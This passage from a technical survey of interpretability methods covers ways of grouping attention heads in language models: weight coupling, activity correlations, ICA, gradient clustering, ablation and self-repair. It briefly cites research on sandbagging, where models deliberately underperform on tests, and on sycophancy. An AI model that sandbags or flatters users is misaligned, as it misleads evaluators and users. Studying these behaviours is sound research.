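Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's total squared singular values in its output direction $\ell$, $p_k$ is the same share for the reader's input direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. For example, a writer might have shares of 80% in direction 1 and 20% in direction 2, and a reader 50% in direction 1 and 50% in direction 3. If the three directions are perpendicular, only direction 1 contributes, so $C^2 = 0.8\times0.5 = 0.4$ and $C \approx 0.63$.

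In a stream of width $d$, the chance level of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$. The squared cosines between a random direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and any weighted average of such terms also averages $1/d$. For GPT-2 small, $d=768$, so the chance level is 0.0013 for $C^2$, or about 0.036 for $C$. A pair of heads that writes and reads every direction equally also has $C^2 = 1/d$, so the coefficient measures selective alignment, not the total amount that one head could pass to another.

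*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) had already compared the subspaces that GPT-2 small's heads read from and write to. Its measure, the projection kernel, ignores the singular values, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its main one.

### The Communication Map

In seven models, Wang computed the coefficient for every pair of components where the first could affect the second. Trained heads were far from randomly oriented. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance for K-composition, and 34% were at least two below. In the pairs below chance, the directions the first head writes to and the second reads from are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. For V-composition, 65% of pairs were "avoidant" in this way. In a randomly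 initialised model, about 2% of pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance on either side.

Being above chance is therefore too weak a criterion for drawing a link, since it would include nearly half of all candidates. Wang instead compares each pair with other trained pairs that have the same type of composition and the same number of layers between them:

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}} ,$$

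where MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Wang converts the $z$-scores to p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to at most 5% of the selected links. This selected 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate links between GPT-2 small's heads. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead, 61% of the links would have disappeared, because the strongest links inflate the standard deviation. A selected link is thus a pair that stands out among similar pairs. Many of the unselected pairs are also coupled well above chance.

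To find groups, Wang ignored the direction of the links and gave each pair of heads a weight from 1 to 3, equal to the number of composition types selected for that pair. Of the 144 heads, 133 formed one connected graph, which the Louvain method divided into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's 12 layers. The modularity was 0.283, which alone doesn't show that the communities are real.

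Nine of ten random seeds gave five communities and one gave six. The adjusted Rand index between the main partition and the other nine averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. In every run, the 30-head community's counterpart contained two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit and all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their attention patterns. Among all earlier heads, the known previous-token head 4.11 had the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads, so the weights alone were enough to recover the main connection in the induction mechanism.

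### Removing the induction community

To test the 30-head community, Wang measured how well the model copies. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128. The loss, a measure of prediction error, averaged 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second. The difference, 12.40, is the induction gain. Wang then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, did the same for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and compared the damage.

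| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain lost | Median loss for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The fourth row is the most informative because its community and controls exclude the known induction heads. Removing head 4.11 alone did almost nothing, and removing the other 24 heads did little more than removing random ones (one random set did more damage, 36.1%). Removing all 25 destroyed most of the copying. The simplest explanation is that some of the 24 heads back up head 4.11. A control that removed 4.11 along with 24 random heads would show whether the choice of those other heads matters.

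Removing the whole community impaired the copying of random tokens and also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, which means a perplexity about 67% higher. Some of that increase is expected, since copying also helps to predict ordinary text.

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models, each time with the community that held the most induction heads:

| Model | Community size | Lost without the five induction heads | Lost without the community | Random sets matched by layer | Random sets from outside the community |
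|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The best evidence for grouping heads comes from GPT-2 medium. Removing its five strongest induction heads hardly affected copying, but removing a community of 47 heads nearly abolished it. A search based on attention patterns alone would therefore have missed most of the mechanism. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because removing random heads was almost as harmful as removing the community, and Wang treats it as a caveat.

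In the larger models, the communities are too big to locate a behaviour. The one in Pythia-2.8B contains 43% of all the heads and more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. To match the number of heads per layer, Wang's control sets had to reuse 222 of the community's own heads. Removing 443 heads from outside the community reduced the induction gain by only 2.9%, so the boundary separates heads that matter for copying from many that don't. But a researcher would still have to search hundreds of heads for the ones responsible.

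Wang also chose the community because its function was already known. The experiment confirms that a group built from weights can contain the parts of a known mechanism, including parts that other methods miss. It doesn't show that a researcher could work out what an unfamiliar community does. The functions of the other four communities in GPT-2 small remain unknown.

Wang pooled the couplings of all the heads to find directions in the residual stream that many heads share. Wang then deleted the two directions most closely tied to a token's position, which destroyed 82% to 96% of the induction gain in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. However, deleting the two position directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 in the GPT-2 models and by more than 8 in the Pythia models, so it is hard to argue that these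 directions serve copying in particular.

### Grouping heads by the shape of their QK matrices

A simpler approach describes each head separately and then groups heads with similar descriptions. One description is the distribution of the squared singular values of $W_{QK}$. The head's attention depends mainly on a few pairs of directions if a few values are much larger than the rest, and on many if the values are similar. The researcher divides each head's values by their average, makes a histogram of the results and runs k-means on the histograms. This takes little computation even for very large models, because the researcher can compute the singular values of $W_{QK}$ from a matrix only as wide as the head dimension.

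An exploratory analysis grouped the heads of the Qwen3 models into six classes by the histograms of their singular values, with the number of classes chosen to make the plots readable. It did not determine whether the classes differ in function. They may not correspond closely to roles, because rotating the directions that a head reads leaves its singular values unchanged. A head that attends to names and one that attends to punctuation could therefore have identical histograms. The method could still help separate broadly focused heads from narrowly focused ones before a more detailed search.

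### Pieces of weight that span several heads

All of these methods for language models treat a head as a unit, but a computation may be spread over several heads that each do other things too. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead break the weight matrices into simpler pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} .$$

Each piece has rank one, so it responds to a single direction $v_c$ in its input and writes a single direction $u_c$. A layer's query matrix contains the queries of all its heads side by side, so one piece can affect several heads.

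A weight matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways, so adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) trains the pieces to meet further conditions. As few pieces as possible should be necessary on any one input, and removing any combination of the unnecessary ones should leave the model's output unchanged. The training includes combinations that an optimiser has chosen to change the output most. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier method of this type to a toy model of induction and recovered the expected mechanism with few pieces.

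Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed an average of 205 at each token position. In the second layer, no query or key piece was confined to one head. This is only weak evidence that the heads share a computation, because a piece covers all the heads unless training shrinks its weights in some of them.

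Bushnaq and colleagues studied attention to the previous token. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention there, so it would usually count as *the* previous-token head. But a single pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, produced this pattern in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no distinguishable difference to that attention.

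This is causal evidence about attention patterns, but not about the model's predictions. The query piece is needed on 96.7% of tokens, and with a different key piece it directs attention to punctuation and line breaks, so it isn't specific to previous-token attention. Each behaviour therefore corresponds to a pair of pieces, and a clustering that puts each head or piece in exactly one group can't represent pieces shared between behaviours.

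The decomposition is also incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with any importance under VPD on each input, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. Using longer adversarial searches, they also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions move from the original ones, was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means the predictions no longer resemble the original ones.

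### Permitted channels and used channels

A high coupling coefficient means that a later head can read what an earlier one writes, but whether it does so on a given input depends on the activations. The earlier head may attend to a sink and write almost nothing, or the later head may attend to a different position. Wang therefore describes the map as one of potential connectivity rather than traffic.

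There is some evidence that strong connections tend to be active. Wang found 2,066 pairs of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small for which the cosine between one neuron's output direction and the other's input direction had an absolute value of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the activity of the two neurons in a pair was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. These correlations don't show that one neuron's output caused the other's activity.

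VPD avoids part of the problem by running the model on text to learn which pieces matter on which inputs, so it isn't purely a weight-based method. Its results include a channel that only some inputs use. One query piece responds strongly to most verbs like "is" and "seems". In phrases such as "it is" and "there is", it usually affects the model's output, because "it" and "there" activate matching key pieces. In "she is" or "they are", the query piece still responds, but it usually has no effect because no matching key piece is active.

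## Grouping heads by their activity

Researchers can also run a model on text, record what each head does and group the heads that behave alike. These groups reflect how the heads act on real inputs, which the weights alone can't show, but they may change when the inputs change. Similar activity also doesn't establish how two heads are related. They may be active on the same tokens because one feeds the other, because an earlier component feeds both, or because both happen to respond to commas.

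### What to compare

| Quantity compared | Two heads count as similar if |
|---|---|
| Attention distributions | They read from the same positions |
| Output size | They write long vectors on the same tokens |
| Output vectors | The content they write varies together |
| Gradient scores | They influence the prediction on the same examples |

These measures can produce different groupings. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and the negative name movers all attend to "Mary", so comparing attention distributions would probably group them together. But the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and the negative name movers lower it, so comparing signed gradient scores would separate them.

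In an early study, *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared the attention distributions of BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between each pair of heads and used it to draw a two-dimensional map in which similar heads lie close together. They found several clusters by eye. Heads in the same layer were often near each other, a pattern that recurs in later work and makes the clusters harder to interpret.

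Researchers can also group heads by how they change during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the complexity of each head in a two-layer model at many points in training. K-means clustering of the resulting curves reproduced the head types they had identified separately, such as previous-token and induction heads.

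### Correlating the size of each head's output

The most complete attempt on language models is Transformer Connectomics, the framework of Li and colleagues. It borrows from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests. The activity of head $i$ at token $t$ is the length of the vector it writes to the residual stream:

$$x_i(t) = \lVert h_i(t)\rVert .$$

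Li and colleagues ran 100,000 tokens of varied text through GPT-2 small. This gave a series of 100,000 numbers for each of the 144 heads, and they correlated every pair of series.

Some of that correlation comes from the input that all heads share. If two heads both write more when the residual stream's vector is long, their activity will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Li and colleagues therefore fit each head's activity as a straight-line function of the stream's length $r(t)$, subtract the fit and correlate what remains. The result is a partial correlation:

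$$\rho_{ij\cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{ij}-\rho_{ir}\,\rho_{jr}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ir}^2)(1-\rho_{jr}^2)}} .$$

For example, suppose two heads have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the stream's length. Their partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22, so more than half of the correlation disappears. However, length is only one property of the shared input, and heads in the same layer were still strongly correlated after this correction.

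Li and colleagues then ran the Louvain method on the positive correlations at a range of resolutions $\gamma$. Their stated rule was to keep the partition with the highest modularity. This rule favours the coarsest partition, because modularity can only fall as $\gamma$ rises.

The published modularities, 0.176 for GPT-2 small and 0.008 for a copy with random weights, don't fit that rule, though. Putting all the heads in a single community scores $1-\gamma$, which is already 0.5 at the lowest resolution. Li and colleagues therefore probably calculated these figures at $\gamma=1$. If they also chose the partition at $\gamma=1$, the bias is in the description of the method and not in the results.

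### Agreement with the IOI roles

Li and colleagues checked whether the communities were meaningful by comparing them with the seven roles of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. They measured the match with normalised mutual information (NMI) and purity. To calculate purity, they found the community that held the most heads of each role, then calculated the share of the 26 heads that were in their role's main community.

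| Communities and labels | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, raw correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, partial correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 small with shuffled role labels, average | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Random-weight model | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A purity of 0.81 to 0.85 means that 21 or 22 of the 26 heads were in their role's main community, compared with about 17 for shuffled labels. Scores this high were rare in 10,000 shuffles (p ≤ 0.006). Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline than the random-weight model because it keeps the communities fixed, and purity depends heavily on their sizes. For example, putting all the heads in one community would give a perfect score of 1.

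Neither baseline controls for depth, which is a serious problem because the IOI roles are ordered by layer. The duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 to 3, the induction heads in 5 and 6, the S-inhibition heads in 7 and 8, and the three kinds of name mover in 9 to 11. Splitting the model into layers 0 to 5 and layers 6 to 11 would give an NMI of 0.43 and a purity of 0.96, both higher than the communities' scores.

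Li and colleagues' communities may therefore match the roles partly because heads at similar depths have correlated activity. The raw correlations score slightly higher, which is consistent with this because they keep more of the shared input. A stricter test would shuffle the labels only among heads in nearby layers. The result shows that training produces communities related to the IOI roles, but not that the method can distinguish roles at the same depth.

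### Shared weights and different training

A second test does control for depth. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, and each group of four shares one key matrix and one value matrix, a design called grouped-query attention. Before collecting any data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would behave more like each other than like other heads in their layer.

The average absolute correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads were also in the same Louvain community, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within each layer. The difference is small, about 3.2 heads out of four instead of 2.7, but far larger than expected by chance.

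This outcome wasn't guaranteed, since heads in a group still have their own query and output matrices. But it is more a check on the measurement than a discovery, because the groups are part of the model's design and heads that share half of their matrices are likely to behave alike.

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M. Both have 12 layers of 12 heads and the same residual stream width, but they differ in their training data, tokenizer, training procedure and positional encoding. For each model, the researchers correlated how strongly the weights connect each pair of heads with the partial correlation of the pair's activity.

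Over all pairs, this correlation was close to zero in both models (−0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M). Within thirds of the network, it was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-160M it fell from 0.40 in the early layers to −0.07 in the late ones. It also fell in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.17 in the early layers to 0.01 in the late ones.

So heads with strong connections in the weights aren't generally active together, and groups based on weights can't replace groups based on activity. Part of the mismatch may come from how Li and colleagues measured connections. Unlike Wang's coupling coefficient, their measure doesn't divide by the size of each head's weights, so a head with large weights appears strongly connected to many others. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in several ways, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

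Links between heads can also vary within one model. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that links within groups of heads were weaker when models deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Spectral clustering in vision transformers

*Pruning as a Lens* applies spectral clustering to the heads themselves, as well as sorting them by their individual attention graphs. The models are two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 72 and 144 heads. They divide an image into patches and add a token that summarises the whole image. For each head, the researchers recorded the highest attention weight from the summary token to any patch in each of 50,000 images. They then used the correlations between the heads' lists of 50,000 values as the similarity matrix for the clustering.

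The groups were poorly separated. The average silhouette was between 0.07 and 0.14 for every number of clusters from 2 to 10, in both models and on two sets of images, compared with 0.89 for the two well-separated pairs in the earlier four-head example. The paper therefore describes the clusters as tendencies rather than sharp groups.

No number of clusters stood out either. For the smaller model on ImageNet photographs, the silhouette score was highest with eight clusters, but the Davies–Bouldin index, another measure of separation, was best with two.

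The broad division was similar on both sets of images, with most heads in the last two or three layers separating from the rest. The finer divisions weren't stable. With three clusters in the larger model, the third consisted of heads from the last three layers on one set of images and heads scattered throughout the network on the other.

The signal may partly explain this. The highest attention weight measures how sharply a head focuses, but not where. A head that focuses on eyes and one that focuses on the background would look alike if both focused sharply on the same images. The result doesn't rule out clearer groups based on what the heads attend to or write.

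### Clustering heads by chosen features

A researcher can instead describe each head with a few task-relevant features. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did this for ESM-3, a model trained on proteins represented as sequences of amino acids. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, often with small changes. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to fill it in using the other copy.

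They began with a saliency score. A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients selected 149 of the model's 1,152 heads consistently across repeated runs. They then measured seven features of each selected head, including how sharply it attends, how strongly it attends at fixed distances, how much it favours particular amino acids, and how well it matches the induction pattern. K-means on these features gave three clusters:

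- 99 heads that attend at fixed distances along the sequence;
- 43 heads that favour particular amino acids;
- 7 induction heads, which attend to the matching position in the other copy.

The induction heads were the smallest cluster and had the largest direct effect on the output. By a gradient estimate, the average direct effect per head was 40.9 for induction heads, 8.5 for heads that favour particular amino acids and 2.6 for fixed-distance heads. The fixed-distance heads seem to work mainly through other components, by helping to establish where each amino acid is within its segment.

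The clusters are easy to interpret partly because of how the researchers chose the features. They had already seen the three patterns when inspecting the heads by hand, and they included a feature for each. K-means could therefore confirm that the patterns account for most of the variation in these features, but it was unlikely to reveal a fourth type of head that no feature describes. Pomerants and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made definitions may have missed other behaviours.

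### Overlapping networks of neurons

Louvain and k-means put each component in exactly one group. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows overlap. It treats the recorded activity $X$ as a mixture of underlying signals $S$ that are as statistically independent as possible:

$$X = AS .$$

The matrix $A$ gives the weight of each signal in each unit's activity. Units with large weights for the same signal form a network, and a unit can belong to several networks.

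Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to MLPs in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the vectors that the MLPs write to the residual stream, 9,216 of them in GPT-2. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each of several tasks, extracted ten networks and masked all the neurons in them, less than 2% of the total. For comparison, they masked a random 15% of neurons. The figures are accuracy percentages, except for question answering, where they are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the right answer.

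| Task | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

The number of units masked doesn't explain the damage. On AG News, masking one network of 15 units lowered accuracy to 67.5%, while masking another of the same size left it at 84.8%.

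The ten networks were important but far from sufficient. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 58 units in the ten networks for SST-2 and masked the rest of the MLP outputs, accuracy was 52.0%, about chance. Keeping 512 networks, which together contained 1,357 units (15% of the total), restored accuracy to the original 91.6%.

It is less clear that the grouping itself mattered. The weights in $A$ tend to be larger for units whose activity varies a lot, so the method probably selects units with unusually large activity. Random sets contain few such units. A better control would match the networks for activity and layer, since most of the selected units were in later layers.

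The damage in larger models was also too general to show what the masked networks do. With ten networks masked, Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on five of seven tasks. Guessing would score above zero on a multiple-choice task, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the networks recur. They extracted ten template networks from 100 texts combined, then looked for similar networks in another 100 texts analysed one at a time. They counted a match if the shared units made up more than 20% of all the units in either network. In GPT-2, one template had 208 matches on encyclopedia articles. In the larger ChatGLM3-6B, no template had more than eight on any type of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few to capture them. The low counts could equally mean that the networks in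 that model aren't stable.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Another approach is to cluster the model's predictions instead of its components. Averaging a head's saliency score over many prompts can hide that the head helps on some and hurts on others. Sorting the prompts by mechanism first would reveal both effects.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed sorting them by gradient. If the model uses the same weights in the same way for two predictions, changing those weights should affect both losses similarly. The method has four steps:

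1. For each prediction $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the model's weights.
2. Scale each gradient to length 1, which gives $\hat g_i$.
3. Turn the angle between each pair of gradients into an affinity:
$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j) .$$
4. Run spectral clustering on the affinities.

Affinity ranges from 1 for gradients in the same direction to 0 for gradients in opposite directions. Perpendicular gradients have an affinity of 0.5, so the clustering has to find groups even though unrelated predictions are linked.

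Michaud and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens that the model had predicted correctly with a probability above 90% and grouped them into 400 clusters. Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, so the correct token was a different number each time.

In most clusters, the model predicted the same token in every example. Michaud and colleagues read the examples and usually found a common reason for the prediction too. Their judgement was informal, and two predictions of the same token may have similar gradients in the later layers even if the model reached them in different ways.

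The method also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". Their data suggest that most tokens depend on several, because the loss on a typical token improves at more than one model size. The method also requires a lot of computation, since every prediction has a gradient with millions of entries.

The clusters contain predictions, so to identify heads, a researcher has to treat each cluster as a separate dataset and score the components on it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an automated version for a small Pythia model, with clusters based on activations, gradients or both. Its circuits consist of features, which are directions in the model's activations, rather than whole heads. Two clusters that each seemed to reflect one mechanism turned out to combine several, so researchers still need to check inside the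 model even when a cluster looks coherent.

A good score for the resulting circuit isn't conclusive either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed addition and entity binding tasks in one dataset. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by keeping the 5% of connections with the highest attribution scores, and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit preserves.

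| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits hardly worked on each other's examples, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Yet the mixed dataset gave a single circuit that worked on both. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the high faithfulness could easily have mistaken this combination for one mechanism.

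Rai and colleagues therefore group the examples before searching for a circuit. They describe each example by its attribution scores for all the connections between components, cluster the examples, and find one circuit per cluster. This description already refers to heads and MLPs, unlike a gradient with respect to the weights. In four tasks and three models, the resulting circuits worked on different examples, even though the clustering did not use task labels. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms that still need testing.

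## Testing a group of heads by removing it

To find out whether a group of heads does a job together, researchers remove the whole group and compare the damage with that from removing other groups of the same size. Similar activity or strong connections can suggest that heads belong together, but they don't show that the model depends on them as a group. Heads that respond to the same input may do unrelated things, duplicate each other's work so that removing one makes little difference, or push the prediction in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

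### Why single-head effects don't add up

Suppose head A and head B can each supply the evidence for "Mary", and either one is enough. Let $a$ be 1 when head A is present and 0 when it is missing, define $b$ the same way for head B, and let the logit difference be $3(a+b-ab)$.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

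The two single-head effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is 3. Gradients don't reveal the joint effect either, because the gradient with respect to $a$ is $3(1-b)$, which is 0 as long as B is present. A third head that did nothing would get the same scores as A and B. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a similar example to prove that a head's activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head.

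For any two heads,

$$\text{effect}(A,B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{interaction}(A,B) .$$

The interaction is 3 in the example. It is negative if A feeds B and B is useless without A. Removing either head, or both, then has an effect of 3, so the interaction is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing heads that can replace each other therefore does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, while removing heads that form a chain does less. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removes heads in pairs to distinguish cooperating heads from interchangeable ones in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

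These interactions can be large. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied models trained on two algorithmic tasks and found that removing a set of redundant components together did 14 times as much damage as their individual effects predicted. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the interactions in the IOI circuit between S-inhibition heads and duplicate-token, induction or previous-token heads, covering all 36 pairs. All were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on what the earlier heads write.

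Their most surprising result was that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference more than doing the same to all 144 heads in the model (4.75 versus 3.68). A group's effect therefore depends on which other heads are still intact. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had also been replaced, because the 118 heads then pushed towards the wrong name.

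### Self-repair and backup heads

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for part of the damage when a researcher ablates an earlier one. The IOI circuit provided the first known example. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57, and zeroing the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

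*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers rather than to backup heads. The negative name movers lower the logit of a name that the model already predicts, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair across a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and found it in many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect.

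To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's removal effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. A head's score is how much the size of its effect grows. For the IOI backups, this score had an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best gradient-based score from the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. The removal score's AUC fell to about 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths that did similar damage.

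The researcher must already know the primary heads to use this method. The method's ranking is also weaker at the top than the AUC suggests, since only four of the top eight heads were documented backups.

A simpler check is to delete the circuit and repeat the search that found it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found no second circuit that performed the task well. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many connections.

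The term "backup" suggests a head that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different explanation. Some components always push against an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They tested this on neurons and parts of attention heads in four models that judged whether statements were true. A component's contribution $E$ to the right answer was close to a straight line:

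$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the earlier signal has its normal value and −1 when it has its value for the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components that the signal could reach, and negative for 52 of them. Seven of the ten testable IOI heads also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

The amount of self-repair would then depend on how far the ablation moves the signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Replacing it with the average of 4 gives $\lambda=0$, but replacing it with zero gives $\lambda=-2$, well beyond the false statement's value of −1. The straight line held only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, so it doesn't predict the effect of such a large change. The evidence also comes mainly from one true-or-false task.

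Gong and colleagues ranked heads by co-activation, or how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers. This ranking located backups with an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as their own method's. But removing its top eight heads, along with the name movers, poorly reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups. The two resulting logit differences were 1.79 apart, compared with 0.99 for the top eight from their own method and 1.24 for random heads.

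### Xu's closure study

Xu tested whether clusters of co-active heads are circuits, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each batch had 2,000 prompts, either synthetic induction sequences or natural text. The procedure, which the study calls a closure test, has seven steps:

1. **Record how focused each head is.** For every prompt, take the head's highest attention weight from the position where the model makes its prediction. It doesn't matter which token receives that weight.
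2. **Binarise at the median.** Give the head a value $s_i$ of +1 on prompts where the weight is above that head's own median and −1 on the rest. Every head is then "on" for half the prompts.
3. **Fit a pairwise Ising model.** This model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes the joint probability of all the values:
$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big) .$$
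4. **Cluster the heads.** Apply spectral clustering to the absolute couplings $|J_{ij}|$ and choose the number of clusters that best matches labels based on what the heads attend to.
5. **Choose one candidate.** Score each cluster by multiplying three quantities: the share of its labelled heads with the most common label, the strength of its internal couplings relative to its external ones, and a factor that favours larger clusters up to a limit.
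6. **Remove the candidate.** Zero its heads' outputs and measure the change in loss, accuracy and the logit of the correct token (the target logit).
7. **Compare it with random sets.** Remove five random sets of the same size and calculate
$$z = \frac{\text{candidate's change} - \text{mean change for the controls}}{\text{standard deviation for the controls}} .$$

The Ising model is meant to separate direct links between heads from indirect ones. If heads A and C agree only because both follow head B, they will be correlated, but their coupling $J_{AC}$ should be near zero. Xu estimated the couplings by using logistic regression to predict each head's value from all the others. The extra complexity may not have helped, because in the two models other than OLMoE, a simpler pairwise measure, mutual information, gave clusters that matched the attention labels about twice as well.

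A candidate group passed only if removing it raised the loss and lowered both the accuracy and the target logit. At least one $z$-score had to have an absolute value above roughly 1.8, and no more than one of the five controls could raise the loss as much.

| Model and prompts | Heads | Change in loss | Controls' mean change in loss | Change in target logit | $z$ for loss / accuracy / logit | Result |
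|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 | +1.8 / −2.0 / −2.7 | Pass |
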